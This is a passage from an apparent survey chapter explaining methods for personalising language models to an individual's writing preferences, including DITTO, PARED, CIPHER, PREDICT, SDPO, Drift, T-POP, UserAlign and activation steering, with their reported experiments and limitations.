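Unlike a choice between two drafts, each of Ines's six emails shows something she would send, with the wording, order and tone already settled. But the emails come without the rejected drafts that methods based on choices need, so they don't show what she would have turned down or which of these features she cares about. To learn her preferences from an email, a method has to find something to compare it with.

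### What to compare a good email with

The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to give the six emails a higher probability, without comparing them with alternatives. This makes everything in them more likely, from her habit of stating the request early to the names of her suppliers. With so few texts, the model may just memorise them. The training also doesn't directly discourage phrases she never uses.

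The obvious comparison is with what the model would have written. Suppose it drafts many answers to the six requests that led to Ines's emails. Every draft has a greeting, and so does every email of hers. But five of her six emails state the request in the first sentence, and only 20% of the drafts do. If someone shows us a text that is equally likely to come from Ines or the model, and its first sentence contains the request, the probability that Ines wrote it is

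0.83 / (0.83 + 0.20) ≈ 0.81

A greeting would leave the probability at 0.5. So if we reward the model for writing texts that look more like Ines's than like its own, it will learn to state requests early and not change its greetings.

This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward that would explain observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is given and the task is to find behaviour that earns a lot of it. Behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward. For example, a reward of zero for every possible email would fit Ines's six, because they would be as good as any others. Researchers therefore look for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour earns more than the alternatives.

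Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, trace the idea to work on apprenticeship learning by Abbeel and Ng in 2004. There the reward is a weighted sum w·φ of measured features, with the overall size of the weights limited to 1. The most that the learner can fall short of the demonstrator, under any such reward, is

max over w of [average of w·φ(demonstrator) − average of w·φ(learner)] = ‖average φ(demonstrator) − average φ(learner)‖

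where the bars stand for the length of the list of differences. If the learner matches the demonstrator's average on every feature, the shortfall is zero whatever the weights are, so nobody needs to know the true ones. Later work replaced the averages with a classifier that tries to tell the demonstrator from the learner. As the learner improves, the researchers refit the classifier to the differences that remain.

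### Ranking the user's emails above the model's drafts

DITTO, the method that Shaikh and colleagues introduced, uses the comparison with the model's drafts to create preference pairs for DPO. For Ines, it would work like this:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on her six emails, each paired with the request it answers.
2. Have the model write ten drafts for each request.
3. Treat each of her emails as preferred to the ten drafts for the same request, and update the model with DPO.
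4. Have the updated model write ten new drafts for each request, and rank everything written so far: her emails first, then the newest drafts, then each older set in turn.
5. Draw new pairs from this ranking and update the model again.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for a few rounds, keeping DPO's reference model fixed.

In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare one of Ines's emails with a current draft. Another 20% compare one of her emails with an older draft, so that old faults don't return, and the remaining 10% compare a newer draft with an older one. After four rounds, the system can form 240 pairs that include one of her emails and 3,600 that compare drafts from different rounds. All of these pairs come from the same six emails, so they add no information about her, but they let training focus on what the model currently gets wrong.

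The ranking assumes that Ines's emails are better than the model's drafts and that later drafts are better than earlier ones. The first assumption is plausible because she picked emails she liked, but it means that even a draft she would have loved counts as rejected. Nothing guarantees the second. Shaikh and colleagues found that models tended to improve from round to round, though the second round was slightly worse than the first, and running more than six rounds eventually made the results worse.

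Ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, suggest that fresh drafts are the most important part. GPT-4 judged which outputs sounded more like the author of a set of emails and blog posts, and the full method won 70.1% of its comparisons. Generating all the drafts at the start reduced this to 57.3%, leaving out the older drafts reduced it to 63.6%, and leaving out comparisons between drafts reduced it to 68.1%. Updating the reference model in every round did the most harm, lowering the win rate to 45.8%, probably because the model then drifted too far and overfitted.

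Shaikh and colleagues also prove that DITTO can do better than the user's demonstrations, judged by the user's own standard, if the trained model ends up close enough to the ideal one. Fine-tuning can only imitate the demonstrations. But we can't check whether Ines's model would be close enough without knowing her reward.

### What sixteen people preferred

The first large test used texts by 20 authors, with seven demonstrations from each. The model was Mistral 7B, and GPT-4 again acted as judge. DITTO's win rate was 71.7% on emails and blog posts and 82.5% on news articles, compared with 56.8% and 73.9% for fine-tuning alone. GPT-4 with the same seven demonstrations in its prompt got 63.9% and 53.7%. DITTO's lead over GPT-4 on emails and blog posts was not statistically significant.

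For the user study, Shaikh and colleagues recruited 16 people on Twitter, many of them PhD students used to writing prompts. Each person chose four email tasks, such as asking an adviser for feedback, and wrote two demonstrations for each of two tasks. That made four demonstrations per person. They could start from a GPT-4 draft, and on average they changed nearly half of it. For the other two tasks, they compared emails from five methods, two at a time, without knowing which method had written which:

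| Method | Model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | Mistral 7B | 68.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Mistral 7B | 55.5% |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | GPT-4 | 51.6% |
| A prompt the participant wrote and refined | GPT-4 | 46.9% |
| No examples | GPT-4 | 27.3% |

The 320 choices amount to 128 per method, so each figure is uncertain by at least 8 points either way. DITTO's lead over every other method was statistically significant, but the differences among the middle three rows could be due to chance. Even experienced prompt writers did no better by describing what they wanted than by giving four examples.

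DITTO used a smaller model than GPT-4, so its lead is more impressive than it looks in the table. But we can't tell how much of the lead comes from matching each person. GPT-4's emails contained far more stock phrases, such as hoping the message finds the reader well. A model trained on anyone's real emails might drop these phrases, and the study didn't include a model trained on another participant's demonstrations for comparison.

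The models tested are also old. Shaikh and colleagues last queried GPT-4 in May 2024, and current assistants may be much better at imitating examples in a prompt.

The pretrained version of Mistral did poorly here, although pretrained models are often easier to steer with examples than assistants are. When Shaikh and colleagues gave it the demonstrations, it won 9.4% of its comparisons with DITTO, and fine-tuning it on the demonstrations raised this only to 10.4%. They suspect that a handful of texts can't teach a model both to follow a request and to write like a particular person.

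A smaller experiment compared demonstrations with choices between drafts. One of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and also made 500 choices between Mistral's drafts. Training on those choices with DPO did not match DITTO. Even when the drafts came from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, it took more than 500 choices to catch up. If neither draft resembles anything the user would write, a model can learn little about the user's style from which one they choose. Only one person was tested, but the result suggests that a model could learn more from Ines's six emails than from an afternoon of her picking between drafts.

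More emails might not add much after the first few. In the tests with GPT-4 as judge, the win rate was 5% better with two demonstrations than with one, 11.9% better with three and 15.4% better with seven.

Training on seven demonstrations took 15 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for fine-tuning alone. The trained models also lost other skills, and some answered programming requests with "I have no idea how to write code." Shaikh and colleagues worked around this problem by storing the changes in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that the system can switch off when the user wants something else.

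### A reward with named parts

DITTO's reward is implicit in the model's probabilities, so Ines can't look at it. Wiliński and colleagues wanted a reward that people could read. Their method, PARED, measures eight features of each answer. Another language model scores its helpfulness and harmlessness, five numbers describe its mix of topics, and the last is its length. A logistic classifier then learns to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers:

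D(answer) = σ(w·P(φ) + b)

where φ is the list of eight features, and P(φ) contains the features, their squares and the product of every pair, which makes 44 terms. The reward is log D. An answer that the classifier considers 81% likely to be a demonstration gets −0.21, and one it considers 50% likely gets −0.69. The weights w show which features raise or lower the reward.

The classifier can only guess once the demonstrations and the model's answers have the same averages on all 44 terms. This is similar to how apprenticeship learning matches averages, but it also matches how much the features vary and how they correlate.

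The simplest use is reranking, in which the model writes several answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Wiliński and colleagues had a 20-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each request and compared the top answer with another chosen at random. Excluding ties, the top answer won 58.2% of the time. The gain was modest even though the classifier was good at recognising demonstrations. Recognising them meant telling GPT-5.1's writing from a smaller model's, which is a different task from choosing the best of 16 answers by the same model, and those answers were often much alike.

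Training on the reward worked better. The table gives win rates against the untrained model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge:

| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| PARED alone | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 65.5% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | not reported | 82.0% |
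| Fine-tuning, then reward for helpfulness and harmlessness | not reported | 73.8% |

The method in the DPO row resembles DITTO without fresh drafts, since it trains the model to prefer each demonstration to an answer the model wrote earlier. The same DPO training did not improve a model that had not been fine-tuned first, which fits with DITTO fine-tuning the model before making any comparisons.

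The method in the last row drops the classifier and pushes two of the features as high as they will go, which made the fine-tuned model worse. The demonstrations evidently contain information about how much of each quality is right, although this may depend on the model. When Wiliński and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma 3, maximising the same two features won 75.9% of comparisons and PARED won 61.8%.

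### Different audiences and the limits of eight features

All but one of these experiments, which used another dataset, involved two audiences, adults and children. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations for both, with instructions to be stricter and more age-appropriate for children. Each audience had its own classifier over the same eight features, and one model learned from both rewards and was told which audience it was addressing. With 4,000 demonstrations and fine-tuning first, the win rate was 80.1% for adults and 91.5% for children, so neither group improved at the other's expense. With Gemma 3, only the answers for children were better than with fine-tuning alone.

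The readable weights were useful when training went wrong. Wiliński and colleagues first fitted the classifier once and left it unchanged while they trained the fine-tuned model. The average answer grew from 574 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The weights showed that the classifier rewarded length, so the model raised its score by writing more. By the end, the classifier usually rated the model's answers as more like demonstrations than the demonstrations themselves, but the win rate was only 58.1%. Refitting the classifier during training kept answers at about 648 tokens and produced the 85.8% win rate in the table.

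The demonstrations set the weights, but somebody has to choose the features, so the method still relies partly on a fixed list. If two drafts had the same length and topic, but one made its request at the start and the other at the end, the classifier would barely distinguish them unless their helpfulness scores happened to differ.

PARED is also far from working for one person. Six emails are too few to determine 44 weights, and even the smaller experiment used 500 demonstrations, split between two groups that the researchers had defined in advance. A model wrote all the demonstrations, so the experiments don't show how well the method works on human writing, which is inconsistent.

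### Turning an edit into a written preference

When a user edits a model's draft, the model can compare the two versions without any extra sampling. CIPHER, the method in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, describes the difference in words and doesn't change the model's parameters. It is part of a more general framework, PRELUDE, which aims to reduce the total amount of editing over time.

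Suppose Ines asks for a reminder about a late invoice. CIPHER finds the most similar past requests, retrieves the preferences it inferred from them, and has a language model merge these into one description. The model writes a draft that follows the description. If Ines deletes the opening pleasantry and moves the request to the first line, a language model infers a preference that would explain the change, such as "direct, with the request first", and CIPHER stores it with the invoice request. If she changes almost nothing, CIPHER stores the description used for the draft. Otherwise, a model asked to explain the lack of edits would infer that she had no preferences.

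Retrieval lets a user have one style for invoices and another for thank-you notes. In the experiments, GPT-4 played a user whose preferences depended on the kind of document, such as bullet points for summaries of encyclopedia articles and an informal tone without a closing for emails about personal problems. The simulated user worked through 200 documents per task. The size of an edit was the smallest number of tokens the user had to insert, delete or replace.

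Compared with an assistant that learned nothing, CIPHER's best versions reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. The emails still needed more than four times as much editing as those from an assistant that knew the true preferences. Inferring one description for all documents made summaries worse than no learning, presumably because it applied the style for one kind of document to the others. Pasting similar past edits into the prompt helped with summaries but hardly at all with emails. Seven human evaluators preferred CIPHER's summary to one written from pasted edits in 11 of 15 cases.

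### Checking the description before using it

CIPHER infers one reason for each edit and never tests it. Ines might have deleted the pleasantry because she dislikes pleasantries, or because she had spoken to that supplier an hour earlier. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) adds two checks.

The first is to test the description by having the assistant use it to write an email, then compare the result with the email Ines wrote for the same task. The assistant revises the description to explain the difference and tries again, up to three times. As in DITTO, the system contrasts the model's attempts with the person's writing, but it changes the written description instead of the model.

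For the second check, a language model splits the description into separate preferences and rates how well each one fits the user's other texts, from −2 (strongly contradicts) to +2 (strongly confirms). PREDICT drops a preference if its average is below 0.25, provided that it has tested it on at least two texts. Suppose one of Ines's invoice reminders suggests that she likes to open with the request and to mention payment terms. Her other five emails might get these ratings:

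| Inferred preference | Ratings | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with the request | 2, 2, 1, 0, −1 | 0.8 | Keep |
| Mentions payment terms | 2, 0, 0, 0, −1 | 0.2 | Drop |

This helps to separate her style from the topic of a particular email, as long as the comparison includes emails on other topics.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also found problems with PRELUDE's tests. The simulated user first decides whether a draft is acceptable, so a draft that satisfies most of her preferences can receive the same amount of editing as one that satisfies all of them. When she does edit, the model's draft influences her final version. The amount of editing also varied widely between drafts written from identical preferences, and it was only weakly related to how well the assistant had inferred the user's preferences. Some of the preferences were also poor tests. Four of the five kinds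 of summary called for something like "short", "brief" or "concise", so they did little to distinguish one kind from another, and requests for clarity reveal little because a model writes clearly without being asked.

Their replacement, PLUME, has the user and the assistant write separately, so the evidence is demonstrations and not edits. Every set of preferences has the same number of parts, and the parts overlap as little as possible and differ from the model's usual style. A language model rates the assistant's text on each part from −2 to +2. The results below are averages for GPT-4o, which learned from five texts per simulated user:

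| What the assistant had | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.49 | −1.07 |
| CIPHER's description (best version) | −0.58 | −0.04 |
| PREDICT's basic version, without the checks | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| PREDICT's description | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| The user's texts in the prompt | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| The texts and PREDICT's description | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| The true preferences | 1.68 | 1.84 |

Most of PREDICT's lead over CIPHER comes from its basic version, which has no checks and works in essentially the same way as CIPHER but uses different prompts. On emails, this version accounts for 0.94 of the 1.14-point difference. Splitting descriptions into parts hardly changed the average scores, though it made results more consistent between runs.

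Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also found that pasting in the user's texts worked as well as using PREDICT's description on emails and better on summaries. The examples were particularly good at conveying a format, such as a screenplay, while the description was better for tone. Combining the two came closest to the results with the true preferences.

A year later, *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) presented a revised method called PROSE. It keeps the preferences inferred at every attempt, not just the last one, and then checks them all. Across four language models, PROSE did 33% better than CIPHER. Adding its description of the user's preferences to the user's texts improved on the texts alone by up to 9%.

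These tests favour descriptions in one respect. The simulated users write from short lists of named preferences, so there is always a correct description to find, which may not be true for Ines.

### Learning from the user's next message

People often comment on a draft rather than edit it. Ines might write "too stiff" or "put the request first", and the model's next attempt is usually better. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues use such replies to train the model itself, so that she doesn't have to repeat them (*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, 2026).

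Their method, a form of self-distillation called SDPO, doesn't ask the model for a new draft. It adds Ines's reply to the original prompt as a message from the future, then calculates how likely the model would have been to write each token of the old draft had it known what she would say. The score for token yᵢ is

Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ]

where x is the conversation up to the draft, o is her reply and π is the probability under the model. Suppose the draft began with "I hope", and the model had given "hope" a probability of 0.60. If her reply reduces that to 0.06, the score is log(0.06/0.60), about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in future. If the probability of "invoice" rises from 0.40 to 0.44, its score is about 0.1. The model with knowledge of the reply thus acts as a teacher for the model without it. One short message can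 correct particular words, whereas a choice between two drafts gives a single verdict on each whole text.

A model can learn little from a reply that is unrelated to what the user just received. In one example, the user receives an email and then asks for the product of 27 and 4, and the scores are close to zero throughout.

Kleine Buening and colleagues first trained models on 14,000 recorded conversations between the public and older versions of ChatGPT. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved slightly on all five benchmarks, which showed that users' ordinary replies contain usable information, although this training was not personalisation. Fine-tuning a smaller Qwen3 model on the chatbot's answers in the same conversations made it worse on all five. Nobody had endorsed those answers, so they were not demonstrations, and users had complained in more than half of the conversations.

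In a test of personalisation, a language model played a user who wanted concise, casual summaries for beginners. After 50 replies from this user, the trained model beat its original version more than 85% of the time, and after 200 replies, more than 95%. It did at least as well as the original model did when given a full description of the user's preferences in its prompt. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 replies, the trained model soon adapted. In another experiment, it learned three compatible preferences in succession and kept the earlier ones.

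The simulated user commented on every summary, but Ines might have to use the assistant for a long time before she had given it fifty useful replies. The 14,000 conversations came from a collection that researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, and the filter kept only about 3% of the original conversations. In the summary experiment, the same model played the user and judged the results, so the win rates measure how well training satisfied that model's interpretation of the preferences.

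A change to the parameters also doesn't record how broadly a comment was meant to apply. If Ines asks for a more formal email because the recipient is a judge, training on her request may make her next email to a colleague more formal too. CIPHER could make the same mistake, but Ines could find the sentence responsible and delete it.

### What each method asks for and leaves behind

| Method | Evidence in the main experiments | Training for each user | What the user could inspect |
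|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 4 to 7 demonstrations | Yes, about 15 minutes | Only the resulting drafts |
| PARED | 500 to 4,000 demonstrations from two groups | None for individuals; one model serves both groups | Weights on eight features and their combinations |
| CIPHER | Edits to up to 200 drafts | None | A description for each past request |
| PREDICT | 5 writing samples | None | A list of preferences |
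| SDPO | 50 or more replies | Yes, an update after each reply | Scores for each token of past drafts |

Training for each user has other problems besides the wait. A company with millions of users would have to train and store something for every one of them. Developers also test a model's safety before release, and *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* warns that the results may not hold after fine-tuning. This is one reason CIPHER keeps a user's preferences in the prompt.

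Training may capture things that Ines can't describe and that a prompted assistant won't imitate. DITTO has the best evidence for this, because the people who wrote the demonstrations also judged the results, but it was compared with prompts to a model that is now several generations old. PREDICT's combination of texts and a checked description needs no training and can use the emails Ines already has, though all the evidence for it comes from simulated users. It would make sense for her to try PREDICT's approach first, and to consider training only if the drafts still sound like the assistant.

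## How can preferences be applied while the model is generating?

A system can train a model on Ines's emails or put them in its prompt. It can also apply Ines's preferences during decoding, as the model picks one token after another.

### Tilting the probabilities

RLHF trains a model to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. We can write down the distribution that does this best without training anything:

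π*(answer) = π_base(answer) × exp(r(answer)/β) / Z

Here π_base is the unchanged model, r is the reward that stands for the user's preferences, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why no other distribution does better, we can rewrite the objective for any distribution π:

average of r − β × KL(π, π_base) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

Only the last term depends on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. Statisticians call this way of constructing π* exponential tilting.

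The same arithmetic works for a single token. Suppose a reminder to a supplier could open with "Hope" (as in "Hope you're well"), with probability 0.6, or "Invoice", with probability 0.4. Ines's reward is higher by 1 for "Invoice", and β is 1. The tilted weights are 0.6 × e⁰ = 0.6 for "Hope" and 0.4 × e¹ ≈ 1.09 for "Invoice". Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 0.36 and 0.64.

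A smaller β changes the probabilities more. With β = 0.5, the probability of "Invoice" would be 0.83, and with β = 5 it would be 0.45. In practice, most methods adjust logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Adding 1 to the logit for "Invoice" has the same effect as multiplying its probability by e and then rescaling so that all the probabilities sum to 1.

Tilting does little for phrases the model would almost never use. If Ines's favourite sign-off has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a reward advantage of 1 raises it to less than 3 in 10,000. The sign-off would need an advantage of about 9.2 to have an even chance of appearing.

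### Why unfinished answers are hard to score

The formula for π* applies to whole answers, but a model has to choose its first word before the rest exists. The exact rule for the next token v is

π*(v | text so far) ∝ π_base(v | text so far) × average of exp(r(finished answer)/β)

where the average is over all the endings that the base model might write after v. Suppose every email that opens with "Invoice" has a reward of 1. Emails that open with "Hope" have a reward of 2 half the time and 0 the other half, so their average reward is also 1. With β = 1, the multiplier is e, or 2.72, for "Invoice" and (e² + 1)/2, or 4.19, for "Hope". The probability of "Hope" therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.70. This is correct because the system will also steer the later words, which makes the good endings more likely than they were.

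Calculating that average would take far too long. If the system considered 40 candidates for each token of a 128-token email and wrote just one ending for each, it would write 5,120 endings.

The shortcut is to score the fragment itself, but a reward model trained on finished answers may do this badly. It might penalise "Invoice 4471 is" for lacking a request and a sign-off, even though the text that follows would supply them.

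### Drift: attributes whose scores add up

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, avoid this difficulty by using a reward that is a sum over tokens, so it can score a fragment as easily as a whole answer. They run a small language model twice on the same text. One prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant, and the other that it is, for example, an emotional AI assistant. The attribute's reward is

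r_i(answer) = log π_small(answer | attribute prompt) − log π_small(answer | plain prompt)

An answer scores high on an attribute such as "emotional" if putting that word in the prompt makes the model more likely to give that answer. Kim and colleagues could try about 40 attributes because they didn't have to collect data or train a model for each one.

The user's reward is a weighted sum of these scores, as with fixed objective axes, but Drift learns the weights from preference pairs. For each pair, it subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen one's on every attribute, then adds up the differences over all pairs. Suppose Ines's totals are 4 for "concise" and −3 for "emotional". Drift scales the weights so that their squares sum to 1, which here means dividing both totals by √(4² + 3²) = 5 to get 0.8 and −0.6. When she makes another choice, Drift adds the new differences to the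 totals and rescales them.

This is very fast, but fixing the length of the weight vector discards information. A user with a faint preference for short answers gets weights of the same size as a user who insists on them, and weights based on one choice are as large as weights based on a hundred. The developer has to set the overall strength through β.

During decoding, Drift adjusts the large model's logits h_LLM with the logits of the small one:

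new logit = h_LLM + (1/β) × sum of p_i × (h_i − h_plain)

where p_i is the weight on attribute i, and h_i and h_plain are the small model's logits with and without the attribute in its prompt. Suppose "concise" raises the small model's logit for "Invoice" by 1 compared with "Hope", and "emotional" lowers it by 0.5. With β = 1 and the weights above, the adjustment is 0.8 × 1 + (−0.6) × (−0.5) = 1.1. The probability of "Invoice" rises from 0.4 to 0.67. Rescaling at every token still ignores how good the possible endings are, so the result only approximates the ideal distribution over whole answers.

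Kim and colleagues tested Drift mainly on invented people, with GPT-4 choosing answers on their behalf. With 50 choices from one person, Drift predicted further choices better than a reward model trained on 500 of that person's choices. Its accuracy levelled off after about 100 choices. Drift also beat a version that used carefully built training data for five attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity, evidently because Drift's longer list of rougher attributes covered people's tastes better.

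The test with real people used six PRISM participants who had each provided more than 50 pairs. Reward models trained on one person's choices did little better than guessing, while Drift reached 70% accuracy for one participant with 50 examples. But the comparison didn't include a model trained on many people's pooled choices, and such models reach 64% to 66% accuracy across PRISM. Some of Drift's accuracy may therefore come from attributes that nearly everyone likes.

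For generation, Drift learned from 100 choices by each invented person and used only the seven attributes with the largest weights. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with Drift beat its own ordinary answers 61% of the time according to a reward model trained on thousands of the same invented person's choices, and 63% according to a GPT judge. Training the model with DPO on the same 100 choices got 53% and 52%. Generating ten answers and keeping the one that a small reward model scored highest got 53% and 54%. Kim and colleagues did not ask real people to judge the new answers.

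The paper gives a formula for the computation required but doesn't report times in seconds. For each token, the large model runs once, and the small model runs once per attribute and once for the plain prompt. With seven attributes, a 1-billion-parameter small model and an 8-billion-parameter large one, we expect this to roughly double the computation compared with running the large model alone, though the passes can run in parallel. Writing ten complete answers would take much more computation.

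Drift also makes the output less predictable. The average uncertainty about the next token rose from 0.27 to 0.63 bits, so Kim and colleagues recommend excluding unlikely tokens before sampling. The two models must divide text into the same tokens, and the developer needs access to the large model's logits.

Drift's weights are readable. One PRISM participant who used language models only to learn languages had a high weight for "concise" and low weights for "old-fashioned", "exclamatory" and "proverb". Ines could check a list like this, but as with any fixed list, Drift can't represent a preference that none of its attributes captures.

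### Amulet and T-POP

Amulet (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) starts from a preference stated in words, such as "Your answer should be concise". It treats the choice of each token as an online learning problem: the system improves its decision in small steps during generation, with no training phase beforehand. It can use information from the user's history only if someone has already put that information into a sentence.

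*T-POP* uses Amulet as its main baseline, but its own method starts without a stated preference. In each round, the system writes two answers at once, the user picks one, and the system uses that choice to update a small neural network that estimates the user's reward. The paper calls this approach "dueling bandits"; "bandit" is an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines has to choose between playing the one that has paid best and trying others to learn more about them. In the dueling version, the gambler only finds out which of two machines did better.

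For the first answer, the system picks the token with the highest value of

π_base(v | text so far) + ω × r(text so far, with v added)

where ω sets the strength of the reward. This isn't quite exponential tilting, because it adds the reward to the probability and always takes the top token. With "Hope" at 0.6, "Invoice" at 0.4 and ω = 1, any reward advantage above 0.2 makes the answer open with "Invoice".

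The second answer should be both good and useful for training the network. Each candidate token gets a bonus, which is larger if the text would differ from the first answer and from earlier pairs in ways where the network's predictions are still uncertain. Suppose the scores are 0.7 for "Invoice" and 0.6 for "Hope", and the bonuses are 0.05 and 0.2. The second answer then opens with "Hope", which has a total of 0.8 against 0.75, and Ines's choice between the two answers will help show whether she minds pleasantries. PReF also uses uncertainty to choose its questions, but T-POP does so at each token as it writes the answer.

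After each choice, the network trains again on all the user's choices so far with the Bradley-Terry loss. The user chooses between finished answers, but the network has to score unfinished ones during generation, and the experiments don't measure how accurate those scores are. Results peaked at a moderate reward weight (ω = 1) and declined at 2 and 5, presumably because the system produced text that scored higher but made less sense.

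GPT-4o played the user, with one of four preferences: creative, verbose, concise or uplifting. The table shows the average scores that a separate reward model gave for alignment with these preferences:

| Model | Ordinary answer | Preference in the prompt | Amulet | T-POP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.355 | 0.365 | 0.415 | 0.498 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.358 | 0.380 | 0.410 | 0.525 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.345 | 0.365 | 0.533 | 0.535 |

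T-POP beats Amulet by a large margin on two models and a negligible one on the third. This is impressive because T-POP had to learn the preference, while Amulet was given it.

The results differ when GPT-4o compares each method's answers with the ordinary ones. T-POP wins 94.2% of the time on average, Amulet about 89.5%, and stating the preference in the prompt about 88.6%. For conciseness, T-POP and prompting tie at about 88%. GPT-4o also supplied the choices T-POP learned from, which could favour T-POP.

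*T-POP* reports a learning curve for one preference, conciseness. Scores rose steeply over the first 20 choices and peaked after 40 to 60, which is a lot of choices to convey a preference that one word can express. The method would be more useful for preferences that Ines can't put into words, but the experiments didn't include any.

The paper gives no running times. At every position, the system considers up to 80 candidate tokens for each of the two answers, so a pair of 128-token answers could require about 20,000 scores. Once the user stops giving feedback, the system needs to write only one answer.

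### UserAlign: searching among finished answers

A system can generate a range of complete answers and then find the one the user likes best, so it doesn't have to score partial answers. UserAlign, from *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, does this with a pool of 20 texts or 40 images, without changing how the model decodes.

It represents each answer as a list of numbers and assumes that the user's reward is a weighted sum of them. Suppose the numbers are brevity and warmth. The curt draft from earlier has 3 and 1, the kind draft has 1 and 2, and Ines picks the kind one. This makes sense only if

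w_brevity + 2 × w_warmth ≥ 3 × w_brevity + w_warmth

which means that warmth has at least twice the weight of brevity. UserAlign discards every set of weights that breaks this rule. Each further choice removes more of what remains. In the main experiments, the numbers came from a general-purpose model that converts texts or images into lists of 64 or 512 numbers without names.

To choose the next pair, the system takes the answer that looks best under its current estimate. It then finds the alternative that could beat that answer by the widest margin under any weights not yet ruled out. The search ends when no alternative could win by more than a preset amount.

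Permanently discarding weights assumes that the user's choices are consistent and free of noise. If Ines clicks on the wrong draft, the system may discard the weights that describe her. It detects a problem only if her choices conflict so much that no weights are left, and then it falls back on the single best estimate. The paper argues that people usually have clear and stable preferences during a short session about one task.

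Assuming that users' choices contain no noise lets UserAlign ask far fewer questions. In a test with requests such as what to cook for dinner, GPT-4o-mini simulated the users. UserAlign asked 19 questions on average, and its chosen answer beat the model's default answer 98.7% of the time. A version that allowed for noisy choices did so 84.7% of the time after 199 questions. But the simulated users had no randomness in their settings, which favors a method that assumes noise-free choices. In a simpler test with only two features, UserAlign also did well with users who made noisy choices.

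A perfectly consistent user could find the best of 20 answers in 19 comparisons by comparing each winner with the next answer, so nineteen questions is a modest result. For 40 images, this method would take 39 comparisons, while UserAlign averaged 49. UserAlign's advantage is in finding a good answer early or searching a large pool. With 1,000 candidates, it reached 96.7% after 20 questions.

The paper also has a study with 960 paid participants. Half of them followed their own preferences, and the rest played a character. The table shows how often people with their own preferences chose the selected answer over the model's default:

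| Task | Choices made | Random answer from the pool | Learning from random pairs | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner suggestions | 5 | 43.8% | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Dinner suggestions | 10 | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images | 10 | 42.3% | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Images | 20 | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |

The random answers serve as a control and show that the pool as a whole was no better than the default. People's choices clearly helped. Picking the pairs cleverly mattered less, and even the nine-point gap in the second row is within two standard errors. Like the PReF and DITTO studies, this one did not compare its answers with answers personalised for somebody else, so some of the improvement may come from answers that almost anyone would like.

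The calculation took 0.13 seconds per question for text and 0.87 seconds for images. The user's time is the larger burden, because UserAlign doesn't reuse answers from one request in the next. Ines might answer ten questions to choose a difficult apology, but not a routine reminder. If none of the 20 drafts sounds like her, answering more questions won't help. However, the method needs only finished texts, so it works with models whose internals and probabilities are hidden.

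### Activation steering

Tilting changes the probabilities that come out of the model. Activation steering, which Dang and colleagues used on cultural values, changes the internal numbers that produce them. To the list of internal numbers, h, the system adds a direction v, multiplied by a strength d:

h_new = h + d × v

If h were (2, 1), v were (0.1, −0.2) and d were 10, h_new would be (3, −1). A negative d moves h in the opposite direction. In real models, h and v each have thousands of numbers, and the system usually makes the change in several layers.

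In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) used this method for restaurant tips, travel plans, recipes and gift ideas. To find a direction for cost, they had GPT-4o write 50 to 80 suggestions for people who want luxury and as many for people on a budget. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal numbers to tell the two sets apart, and used its coefficients as v. They made similar directions for ambiance, age group, time of day and cuisine. Each direction is computed once and can then be used for every user.

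They measured the effect by comparing the model's suggestions with real Yelp reviews of, for example, expensive and cheap places. In five open models with up to 9 billion parameters, stronger steering generally produced suggestions closer to the intended kind of review, but the text became incoherent above a strength of 30 in three of the models and 10 in the other two. A strength that is safe for one model may therefore be too high for another.

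Steering several preferences at once means adding several directions, each with its own strength. If two directions overlap, increasing one preference also changes the other. For example, if both have a length of 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, adding 10 units of the first also adds 5 units along the second. Bo and colleagues therefore tested only the two preferences whose directions overlapped least, cuisine (Asian or American) and age group (children or adults).

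This pair combined well, with the effect of each preference depending mostly on its own strength, although the range of effects shrank slightly when both were strong. When the user asked about restaurants in San Francisco, the model recommended a Japanese bar with sake when steered towards Asian food and adults, and a fortune cookie factory when steered towards Asian food and children. With American food and adults, it recommended The Slanted Door for its "contemporary American dishes", although the restaurant is Vietnamese. One example can't show that steering caused the mistake, but a system that pushes every answer towards a preference could well distort facts to fit it.

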